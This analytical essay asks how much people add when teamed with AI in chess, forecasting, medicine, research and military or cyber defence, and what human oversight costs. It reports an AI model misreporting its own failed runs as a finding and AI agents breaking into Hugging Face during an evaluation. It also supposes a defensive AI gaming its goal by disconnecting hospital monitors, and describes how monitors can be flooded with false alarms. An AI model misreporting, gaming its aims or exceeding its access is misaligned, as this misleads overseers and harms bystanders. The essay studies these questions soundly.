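The decline of the centaur may be peculiar to chess, which is a single game with fixed rules. The broadest evidence from other fields is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments on people working with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

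### Which partner is stronger alone

The experiments measured accuracy, error or quality on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores on a task vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

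That average combines two opposite results. The team beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better alone.

| Experiments | Average synergy, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
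| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Generative AI only, 2026 update | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The hotel-review and bird experiments fit this well, since the team did worse than the AI alone only on the hotel reviews, where people were less accurate than the AI. The arithmetic of overrides predicts the same pattern, but Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is still a hypothesis.

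The meta-analysis compared different tasks at roughly the same time, whereas centaur players kept to one task while their engines improved. The split in the results therefore implies that a field will go from gains to losses once its machines outperform its people, provided the tasks on either side of the split are otherwise alike, which the experiments were not designed to test.

The type of task mattered as well. Most of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options, and in those the teams showed a loss. In tasks such as writing a text or making an image, they showed a small gain, but with only 34 comparisons it could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think such work combines an idea, which a person may supply better, with a lot of routine detail, which a machine fills in at least as well. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* describes a similar gain in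 a game of guessing a hidden word, in which each player saw the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the machines in the 2024 set were simple classifiers, so the set's results may not hold for language models. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 set. Average synergy was again negative, at −0.35.

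The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that the human contribution is shrinking as machines improve. Both averages are uncertain, and if the true values were equal, a gap that large would still appear about three times in ten. The newer figure comes from 54 experiments, and without the eight outliers it is −0.20. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which can take years to appear, so few of its experiments can have tested the models of late 2026.

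Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work showed more synergy than teams that did not. The researchers caution that this result is exploratory and that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The result agrees with the later history of centaur chess, in which people helped more by preparing openings than by overruling the engine's moves.

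### How much a weaker judge can add

A weaker judge can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a storm model is typically off by 100 miles and a forecaster working separately by 150. How much the forecaster can add depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The forecaster's view deserves some weight only if the correlation is lower than the model's typical error divided by the forecaster's, here 100/150, or 0.67.

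With a correlation of 0.3, the best mixture gives the forecaster 23% of the weight and has a typical error of 93 miles, a useful improvement on the model's 100. A plain average of the two has a typical error of 102 miles, slightly worse than the model alone.

If the model's error then falls to 50 miles while the forecaster's stays at 150, the forecaster helps only if the correlation is below 0.33. At a correlation of 0.3, the best mixture gives the forecaster about 1% of the weight and reduces the error by a small fraction of a mile. The forecaster is as accurate as before but now has almost nothing to add, and insisting on a plain average of the two forecasts would raise the error from 50 miles to 86.

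*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result for people who misjudge how far the AI's information overlaps with their own. If the overlap is small, the team can outperform both the person and the AI alone at every level of AI skill up to the point where the AI should replace the person. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI lowers performance because the person misuses it, so the team can outperform both only once the AI is good enough to outweigh the misuse. As the overlap grows, the range of AI skill over which the team has this advantage narrows.

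People and language models may overlap a good deal in what they contribute. In scientific work, both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on real-world forecasting questions, current models' errors did not naturally differ enough from people's for a joint gain. Prompts designed to push the models towards different errors had little effect.

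### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasting is one of the few fields outside games that score people and machines on the same real decisions year after year. Every six hours while a storm is active, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict the position of its centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. They consult many computer models first, so the official forecast comes from a human-machine team. After the season, the Hurricane Center scores the official forecasts and each model's own forecasts against what the storms did.

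The centre first used AI-based models in live forecasting in 2025. Google DeepMind developed the one that stood out, in partnership with the centre. That model predicts a storm from patterns in past weather, whereas traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 beat every model except DeepMind's, which was slightly better for the first three days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts at ranges of two to five days. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI beat the official forecast at nearly every range, but the centre's Atlantic figures don't support so broad a claim.

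In 2026 the gap was much wider. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for storms up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days. The two were level on storm strength.

#### Did the forecasters have the model in time?

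Forecasters can use a model only if its output arrives before the forecast is due, and many models finish too late. The official forecast based on conditions at 12:00 goes out at 15:00, but the US government's main global model finishes its 12:00 run at about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the run from six hours earlier, after a program shifts it so that its predicted 12:00 position matches the storm's actual one.

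The centre's comparison includes only "early" models, those that forecasters could consult before the deadline. DeepMind's model was one of these in 2025, although it was missing at the start of the season and the comparison leaves out the first two storms. Some other AI models did not reliably arrive on time. DeepMind's model has the same label in Franklin's 2026 figures as in the centre's report, so late delivery probably does not explain why the forecasters fell behind.

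If so, forecasters would have had smaller errors on average by copying DeepMind's track every time, so their contribution to track accuracy in 2026 was negative.

#### What the forecasters were trying to do

Hindsight explains part of the 2025 result, because nobody knew at the start of that season which of the many models would turn out best. The forecasters were also still learning how far to trust the new ones. Both explanations are weaker for 2026, when DeepMind led for the second year.

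Forecasters want their forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. A model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer to shift theirs gradually until they are sure a change is real. They accept some loss of accuracy for this because officials use the forecast to order evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, with better timing.

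A steady forecast has value that average error does not measure. But a program could also smooth successive forecasts, so a fair comparison of steadiness would be between the forecasters and a smoothed version of DeepMind's track.

Software has already taken over other parts of the forecaster's judgment. A program called HCCA was the best guide to storm strength in 2026, ahead of DeepMind and the official forecast. It blends the better models and corrects their known biases, which is close to what the amateurs of ZackS did when they decided which engine to trust.

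In 2025, the official forecasts, made by people, were better than the models at one of the hardest parts of storm forecasting, predicting when a storm will strengthen very fast. Overall errors in predicting storm strength were still larger than usual because so many Atlantic storms intensified quickly.

The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, are a strong example of augmentation. According to NOAA, the centre's parent agency, the official five-day track errors for the storm were about half the recent average. DeepMind's errors were equal or slightly smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) credits its model with helping the forecasters predict both the landfall and the rapid strengthening.

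Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer, rejects the idea that AI will replace forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he argues that experts have to keep evaluating new tools and give the public one coherent message about the risk. He also says the official forecast is better than any individual model. That was true in a comparison covering 2023 to 2025 that did not include DeepMind's model, but it does not hold in the 2025 and 2026 track figures.

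### Medicine

Outsiders can rarely score each of a doctor's decisions the way they can score hurricane forecasts. Most of the evidence on doctors therefore comes from written cases, which give the doctor and the machine the same information.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases, and half could use a language model alongside their usual reference works. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

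That puts the model at about 90%, some 14 points above the physicians who used it. Using the model gave the physicians almost no improvement even though it was much better than they were, so they must have ignored or missed most of the help it could have given them.

Inexperience may be part of the reason. In a similar trial of 92 physicians, run from November 2023 to April 2024, only 24% described themselves as frequent users of language models, and about a fifth had used one once or never (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). The amateurs of ZackS, by contrast, had long practice with their engines. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people in experiments cannot adapt how they work with the machine if they get no chance to learn. A trial with practised users might have a different result.

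Another reason appears in radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same images.

Some trials are less discouraging. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises one in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with conventional searching or no help. It also summarises a study in which a newer reasoning model outperformed physicians on several tests, including real emergency cases. The first measures what the model adds to doctors and the second compares the model with doctors, so neither measures what a doctor adds to the model.

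Trials that include the AI alone may still test it on few cases. In the trial of 92 physicians, graders scored 400 cases, of which 176 came from physicians using the model and 25 from the model by itself. A modest difference between the two would be hard to detect with only 25 cases from the model alone.

The strongest medical evidence for working with AI comes from breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. That is an important gain for the women screened, and it was measured in real patients rather than written cases.

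The trial shows that radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, but not whether they improved on the AI, because no group of women had the AI alone read their scans. If the AI alone would have found 75% of the cancers, the radiologists raised the share found by 5.5 percentage points, and if it would have found 85%, they lowered the share by 4.5 points. Either is compatible with the trial, and a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist on each scan needs to know which is true.

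Trials that use written cases have the opposite weakness. They measure the part of medicine most like chess, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A doctor's skill at noticing things and asking questions doesn't affect the results.

### Research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried handing its staff's work to six AI models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave them 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders judged the results by the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

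In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models met 65% of that standard on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

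A person who understood the experiment would have caught that mistake, and Hong and colleagues stress that work of this quality still needs someone to check and repair it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all still fell short of the employee standard in November.

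In this kind of work people are still the stronger partner, and the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that such teams tend to do better than either the person or the machine alone. Epoch compared the models with a standard for finished work, but did not measure whether its staff work better or faster with a model than without one.

Mathematics went differently in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Nobody chose the model's next step as it worked, yet it produced results that mathematicians had been seeking.

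Fewer than one problem in ten yielded any result. That rate would be useless in a hospital, but it is good enough in mathematics, where a failed proof does little damage and a proof-checking program can confirm a correct one. People therefore don't have to judge which answers to trust, a task that weak partners do badly. A small human role remains, since OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

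Google DeepMind took a more collaborative approach in December, when the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. The proof does not show how much his guidance helped. To find out, someone would have to give the same agents the same problem without him.

### Where people still add something

Across these fields, people add most where they are still better than the machine at the task as a whole, as in Epoch's open-ended work. They also seem to add something when each side has its own part of the job, and when the task is to create something instead of choosing from a list. The evidence suggests that people don't help when the machine is stronger and they make the final decision on each answer, as with hotel reviews, diagnoses and storm tracks.

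The boundary depends on whether rules can settle how good the work is, not on how hard the work is. Many of the mathematical problems were far harder than designing a chart in Epoch's house style, but a program can check a proof by applying rules, while someone has to judge whether a chart communicates well. Chess is like mathematics in this respect, because the result of the game settles who played better.

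That boundary is moving. Epoch dropped one charting task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow, with people correcting the machine's output until it is good enough and then handing the task over.

### Is the period of joint advantage getting shorter?

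Hurricane forecasting suggests that the human contribution may shrink faster in other fields than it did in chess. In timed chess, human-engine teams kept some advantage for about nine years after the first freestyle tournament. AI models joined the hurricane centre's operations in 2025, and that season one of them was more accurate than the official track forecasts at several ranges. Forecasters have never had a year in which they clearly improved on DeepMind's Atlantic tracks at short range.

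But the answer depends on where the count begins, as it does in chess. Forecasters had worked with physics-based models long before 2025, and from 2023 to 2025 their track forecasts had about the same skill as the best blends of models. The partnership lasted a long time and ended quickly if we count from the first useful computer model, but it had hardly begun if we count from the arrival of AI.

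The evidence from the other fields does not support even that limited an answer. The medical trials used different models, cases and doctors, so their results cannot be read as a trend over time. Epoch's tests are only weeks apart and include no human-machine teams. The meta-analyses cover several years, but they compare different experiments, and the change in average synergy between them could be due to chance.

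Measuring this properly would mean repeating one task with each new generation of machine and recording how well the person, the machine and the team did. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues adds new studies automatically, so it could in time show whether synergy falls as models improve, but only if more experimenters test the AI alone.

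## How far does defence against an autonomous opponent resemble chess?

Chess might be a better guide to defence than to weather forecasting or medicine, because a defender, like a chess player, faces an opponent who is trying to win. The evidence comes from air combat, where AI pilots have flown against people; missile defence, where machines have fired under human supervision since the 1990s; and the protection of computer networks.

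### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a simulated dogfighting contest among AI systems. The winning system, built by Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset. It won all five rounds, and the pilot never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Its main tactic was to fly straight at the opponent, fire, and then turn away, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart, partly because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris.

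The simulation also favoured the machine by giving it perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). The contest was about as close to chess as air combat can get, with one opponent, fixed rules and a full view of the position.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved AI pilots into the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, which flew mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s in 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but did not do so during the dogfights.

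The results are classified, so nobody outside the programme knows who won. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in earlier simulations, but that those simulations did not penalise it for overloading the airframe. The engineers added a limit on airframe load before the live flights. This must have ruled out some manoeuvres, but the public record does not show how much it weakened the AI.

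In 2025 the tests moved beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles. Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence company, flew a Gripen E fighter controlled by an AI agent called Centaur against a Gripen D with a human crew. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire the simulated weapons. Helsing (2025) said that a safety pilot could take back control at any time, but it published no score.

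In TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), Saab compared long-range air combat to playing chess at supersonic speed. In the same report, Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, who flew with the Centaur agent, said that a human win against an AI-supported opponent was "not a given". He thought some pilots still had a chance, but that this would change fast. Wandt's company sells the aircraft, but he was also one of the few people who had seen the agent work from the cockpit.

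The 2026 tests relied less on ideal information and special aircraft. In April, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot changes between human and AI control with one switch. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI systems, and DARPA's next goal was combat at longer range. DARPA's programme manager had said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform in real war.

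In each of these flight tests, a person on board could take over. Nobody did so in the 2023 dogfights, so this safeguard did not directly hinder the AI. But the tests involved no real weapons or bystanders, so the safety pilots were guarding against a crash. The tests did not show whether they could have caught the AI choosing a wrong target.

Software can also enforce some limits, so that nobody needs to watch for them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on the X-62A. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still return to a safe condition, such as level flight, without breaking a limit on the way. While there is a comfortable margin, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system mixes in more of the recovery manoeuvre, and at the extreme it replaces the pilot's command completely.

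The researchers flew 14 test scenarios with a human pilot, who in some cases deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, acceleration or position. The system kept the aircraft within them every time. Older safety devices often switch abruptly to a fixed recovery manoeuvre at the expense of the task, whereas this one doesn't intervene until the aircraft nears a limit. An AI pilot could work under the same limits. However, the method needs limits that engineers can write as a formula, such as "stay below 30,000 feet". A rule like "do not fire on a friend" is hard to write this way because it depends on knowing who the friend is.

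Officials have also promised to keep people involved in firing weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as combat speeds up, commanders may begin to see the human as a bottleneck. Missile defence had already become fast enough for this decades ago.

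### Missile defence

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The US Navy's Aegis system, which combines radar and missiles on warships, can also fire without approval for each shot. Engineers built the automatic modes because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step of an interception.

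In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system worked as intended against ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life, but Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

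The first was a British Tornado, which the system classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew followed its procedures, which included electronically querying the aircraft's identification equipment, and fired a single missile. It destroyed the aircraft three minutes after the system classified it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication.

The second case is more instructive, because commanders had already tried to put a person back in charge. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone had to check again before anything could fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the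 battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had followed their training, which taught them to trust the software but did not prepare them to supervise it. A general described supervision to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley considers it harder than operating a weapon by hand, because people are poor at staying alert while nothing happens and slow to regain their grasp of a situation when something does.

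In response, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a request. Iraq happened to fire no more of them at areas Patriot was defending, so it is unknown how many interceptions the restriction would have prevented.

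Friendly fire has continued. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down a Navy fighter that, according to New Lines Magazine, it had mistaken for a missile launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and on 4 December another US aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) does not report whether automation played a part in any of these incidents, so they are weak evidence about machines, but they show that modern forces still find identification hard, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

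### Cyber defence

Attacking and defending computer networks takes only software, not aircraft or missiles, so people can more easily leave the whole contest to machines. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested the defensive half. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws and patched 43, taking about 45 minutes on average per patch. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

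These were impressive results for 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since. But the seven teams' combined work still left 27 of the 70 planted flaws open, and an attacker may need only one of them.

A finished patch protects nobody until people install it. Its release can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. An organisation that took two weeks to test and approve each patch was therefore already too slow on average. If AI shortens the attacker's work to hours, approval becomes most of the defender's delay.

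Autonomous systems have also carried out attacks outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Rules and information

Sparrow and Henschke argue that machines do not yet direct wars better than people because simulations are poor, and the same weakness could limit AI pilots. Helsing estimated that, before its third Gripen flight, Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours. That experience came from simulated combat, and a real opponent may do something the simulation left out.

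Black and Darken (2024), two researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, make a similar point about military wargames. They argue that chess and Go have fixed rules and known variables, while a realistic combat simulation has far more possible situations and less predictable outcomes. Nobody can write down the rules of a war in advance, and this is a harder problem than the number of situations, since chess engines don't examine every line either.

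Patriot is an example of how automation designed for one set of rules can fail under another, as a chess engine would if entered in a different game. Its designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything approaching Safeguard would have been hostile, but Patriot operated in the lower sky, which was full of friendly aircraft. Hawley found the borrowed logic too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases there.

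Officers who plan a campaign or decide which mode to use may remain useful in defence because they can recognise a situation the machine was not built for. The Patriot operators of 2003 had much less information, since they saw the sky through the machine's radar and classifications. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and an identification system that performed very badly. Because the operators saw little that the machine did not, they could correct few of its mistakes.

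Hidden information gives a person a role only if the person has a source the software lacks, such as a phone call from an air base about a returning flight. Even then the role may not last, because once engineers connect the base's flight plans to the air-defence battery, the software can use them too, and faster. People keep an advantage longest with information that is hard to put into a machine, such as a suspicion that the enemy is staging a provocation.

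### Clocks and engines

A chess player's clock runs only on that player's turn, and the opponent cannot make it run faster. In defence, the attacker largely sets the pace. If 30 missiles arrive over three minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only nine. However skilled the operator is, the other 21 get through unless the machine may fire without approval.

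Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical of automation, accepts this. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass attack, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can be overwhelmed. Brookings similarly says that in missile defence generally, a person adds delay and makes interception less likely but still has an essential role. In chess, a slow partner wastes some of the team's time, but by the end of the centaur era engines needed little time to play superbly. In missile defence, the same slowness can leave the defender no chance to respond.

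Defenders can do some of their work before an attack begins. A network defender can search for flaws months ahead, and an air force can set its limits before take-off. ZackS and the centaurs of 2014 also did their most useful work beforehand, by preparing openings.

The two sides' machines may also be unequal. A government may face a criminal group that uses an older model, or a small company may face a state whose model is better than any on sale. A defender whose machine is well ahead can slow it down with human checks and still keep up, just as a large head start let Shin Jin-seo lose ground to KataGo and still have a chance of winning. If the attacker's machine is as good, the checks directly reduce the defender's chances.

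### Friends on the board

A chess player always knows which pieces belong to the opponent, but a defender has to pick out attackers from the friends and bystanders who share the sky or the network and usually far outnumber them. During the 30 days of the 2003 Iraq campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriot air defence system faced nine missiles.

When enemies are rare, even a very accurate system makes serious mistakes. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but it made only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friend. Most alarms are therefore worth doubting, as they are for a human reviewing a chess engine that rarely errs.

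In missile defence, unlike in chess, the value of human involvement depends on how many missiles arrive amid the air traffic. Suppose a second look by a person would have prevented one of the two shoot-downs but let one missile in ten through. Against the nine Iraqi missiles, saving that aircraft would have meant letting through 0.9 missiles on average. If 100 missiles had come through the same air traffic, it would have meant letting through ten. The second look could be right in the first case and disastrous in the second, even though the person is equally skilled in both.

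After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control because it expected future wars to combine missile attacks with skies crowded with aircraft. It also observed that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design that had failed in Iraq. A defender may not know until an attack begins whether it needs more operator control or more automation.

Defenders also rarely face a single opponent who plays one game at a time. Several attackers can strike at once, and a failed attempt may lose them only a cheap drone or an account while helping them learn what the defence overlooks. An attacker with a copy of the defender's software can search it for a blind spot in private, as researchers did to find the ring of stones that defeats Go programs, and exploit it only when the stakes are high. Even a machine that is stronger on average can then lose, so a person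 who knows about the weakness can be worth having.

### Does a defender only need a draw?

In chess, a slightly weaker side can usually still draw. If this carried over to defence, it would help defenders greatly, because a defender with a slightly weaker machine, or one slowed a little by human control, might still expect to hold off an attacker.

The resemblance depends largely on how one counts losses. If a side plays 100 games of chess, draws 98 and loses two, it scores 49 points, which the Elo formula converts into a negligible deficit of about seven points. If the 100 games are instead attacks on a power grid, each loss is a breach. At a 2% risk per attack, the chance of getting through all 100 without a breach is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A defender almost as strong as the attacker would therefore have about an 87% chance of being breached at least once.

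Whether a breach means defeat depends on what lies behind the defence. One nuclear warhead that gets through may destroy a city, and Hawley explains that Safeguard's designers could accept extreme automation because the system was meant for nuclear war. One conventional missile may hit a runway that engineers repair overnight. A stolen password may give an intruder access to a single laptop, or to a factory's controls if nobody has separated the two. A defender can therefore create some of the margin for error that the rules give a chess player by keeping backups and spare equipment, dividing networks into compartments, and layering defences.

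Layering defences can make a large difference. If three independent defences each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, and the chance of stopping 100 attacks in a row is about 90%. The table shows what happens if human approval slows a layer so that it stops only 85%.

| Three independent layers | Attacks that get through | Chance of no breach in 100 attacks | Chance of no breach in 1,000 attacks |
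|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| Approval needed at one layer | 1 in 667 | 86% | 22% |
| Approval needed at all three | 1 in 296 | 71% | 3% |

With 100 attacks, a defender could keep a person in one layer at only a modest disadvantage. This is the closest equivalent to the drawing margin in chess, and it supports the view that a slightly weaker side can defend successfully. But the margin narrows as attacks become more frequent, and an attacker who can easily copy an autonomous system can launch many more of them.

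The figures also assume that the layers fail independently. If all three run the same software and overlook the same attacks, a weapon that gets past the first will get past the others. One attack in ten then succeeds, and the defender has almost no chance of stopping all 100. A chess player loses nothing by relying on a single excellent engine, but a defender who does the same may have no effective backup.

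## What does it cost to keep people in control?

Requiring a person to approve a defence system's actions slows the system down, and chess gives no reason to accept that delay. A chess engine is designed only to win, which is all its user wants, and no good move harms a bystander. The only thing a player can gain by overruling the engine is therefore a better move.

A defensive AI may have the wrong aim. If a hospital judges its network defence by the number of break-ins, disconnecting the patient monitors would lower that number, and a capable system might find that option before anyone had ruled it out. A system with the right aim can still mistake a friend for an attacker, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003. Human control is worth keeping when it prevents more harm than it causes by weakening the defence.

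People can keep control by approving every action before it takes effect, vetoing actions that a monitor has flagged, setting aims and limits in advance, or keeping the power to stop the system. Armies and companies usually combine these methods. Any of them can weaken the defence, because people block good actions by mistake, the system has to wait, or the arrangement rules out something useful.

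Some forms of control cause much longer delays than others. Approval delays every action until someone reviews it, so a queue grows whenever attacks arrive faster than the reviewers can work. A veto delays only the flagged actions, but during an attack those may be the urgent ones. Limits cause almost no delay during an attack, since software can check them in a fraction of a second, but people need time to agree on them beforehand and to change them when an attacker tries something new. The power to stop a system causes no delay until someone uses it. After that, the damage depends on how much the system can still do before it halts.

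### Ten thousand actions a day

A system that protects a large company's network might, for example, take 10,000 actions a day, such as blocking a connection or locking an account. If a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the checks would take 83 hours a day. More than ten people would have to work eight-hour shifts without a break, even if the actions arrived evenly through the day. If half of the actions came in a single hour of heavy attack, the company would need about 42 reviewers in that hour.

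If a monitor flags 0.5% of the 10,000 actions, one person can check all 50 in 25 minutes. How much protection this gives depends on which actions the monitor flags. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 would do harm, such as by locking out a customer, and the reviewer is as good as the one in the earlier override example, who caught half of the bad decisions and wrongly blocked 2% of the good ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that still happen | Good actions blocked | Review time per day |
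|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | none |
| Approving every action | 10 | about 200 | 83 hours |
| Vetoing 50 flagged actions, 16 of them harmful | 12 | about 1 | 25 minutes |
| Vetoing 50 flagged actions, 4 of them harmful | 18 | about 1 | 25 minutes |

Requiring approval for every action prevents ten harmful actions but blocks 200 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action does, on average, more than 20 times as much damage as a blocked good action would have prevented. With a good monitor, the reviewer prevents eight harmful actions and blocks almost no good ones.

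With a poor monitor the reviewer is just as busy, but 16 of the 20 harmful actions never reach them. Reviewing 50 actions chosen at random would be worse, since the reviewer would see a harmful one on only about one day in ten. An attacker who learned what triggers the monitor could also flood the reviewer with false alarms, and a thousand of them would take more than eight hours to clear.

### Approval at the speed of Maven

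The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put human approval of targets under more pressure than any earlier war. US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The campaign shows how human approval works when software proposes targets very fast, although Maven is a tool of attack and Iran was not an autonomous opponent.

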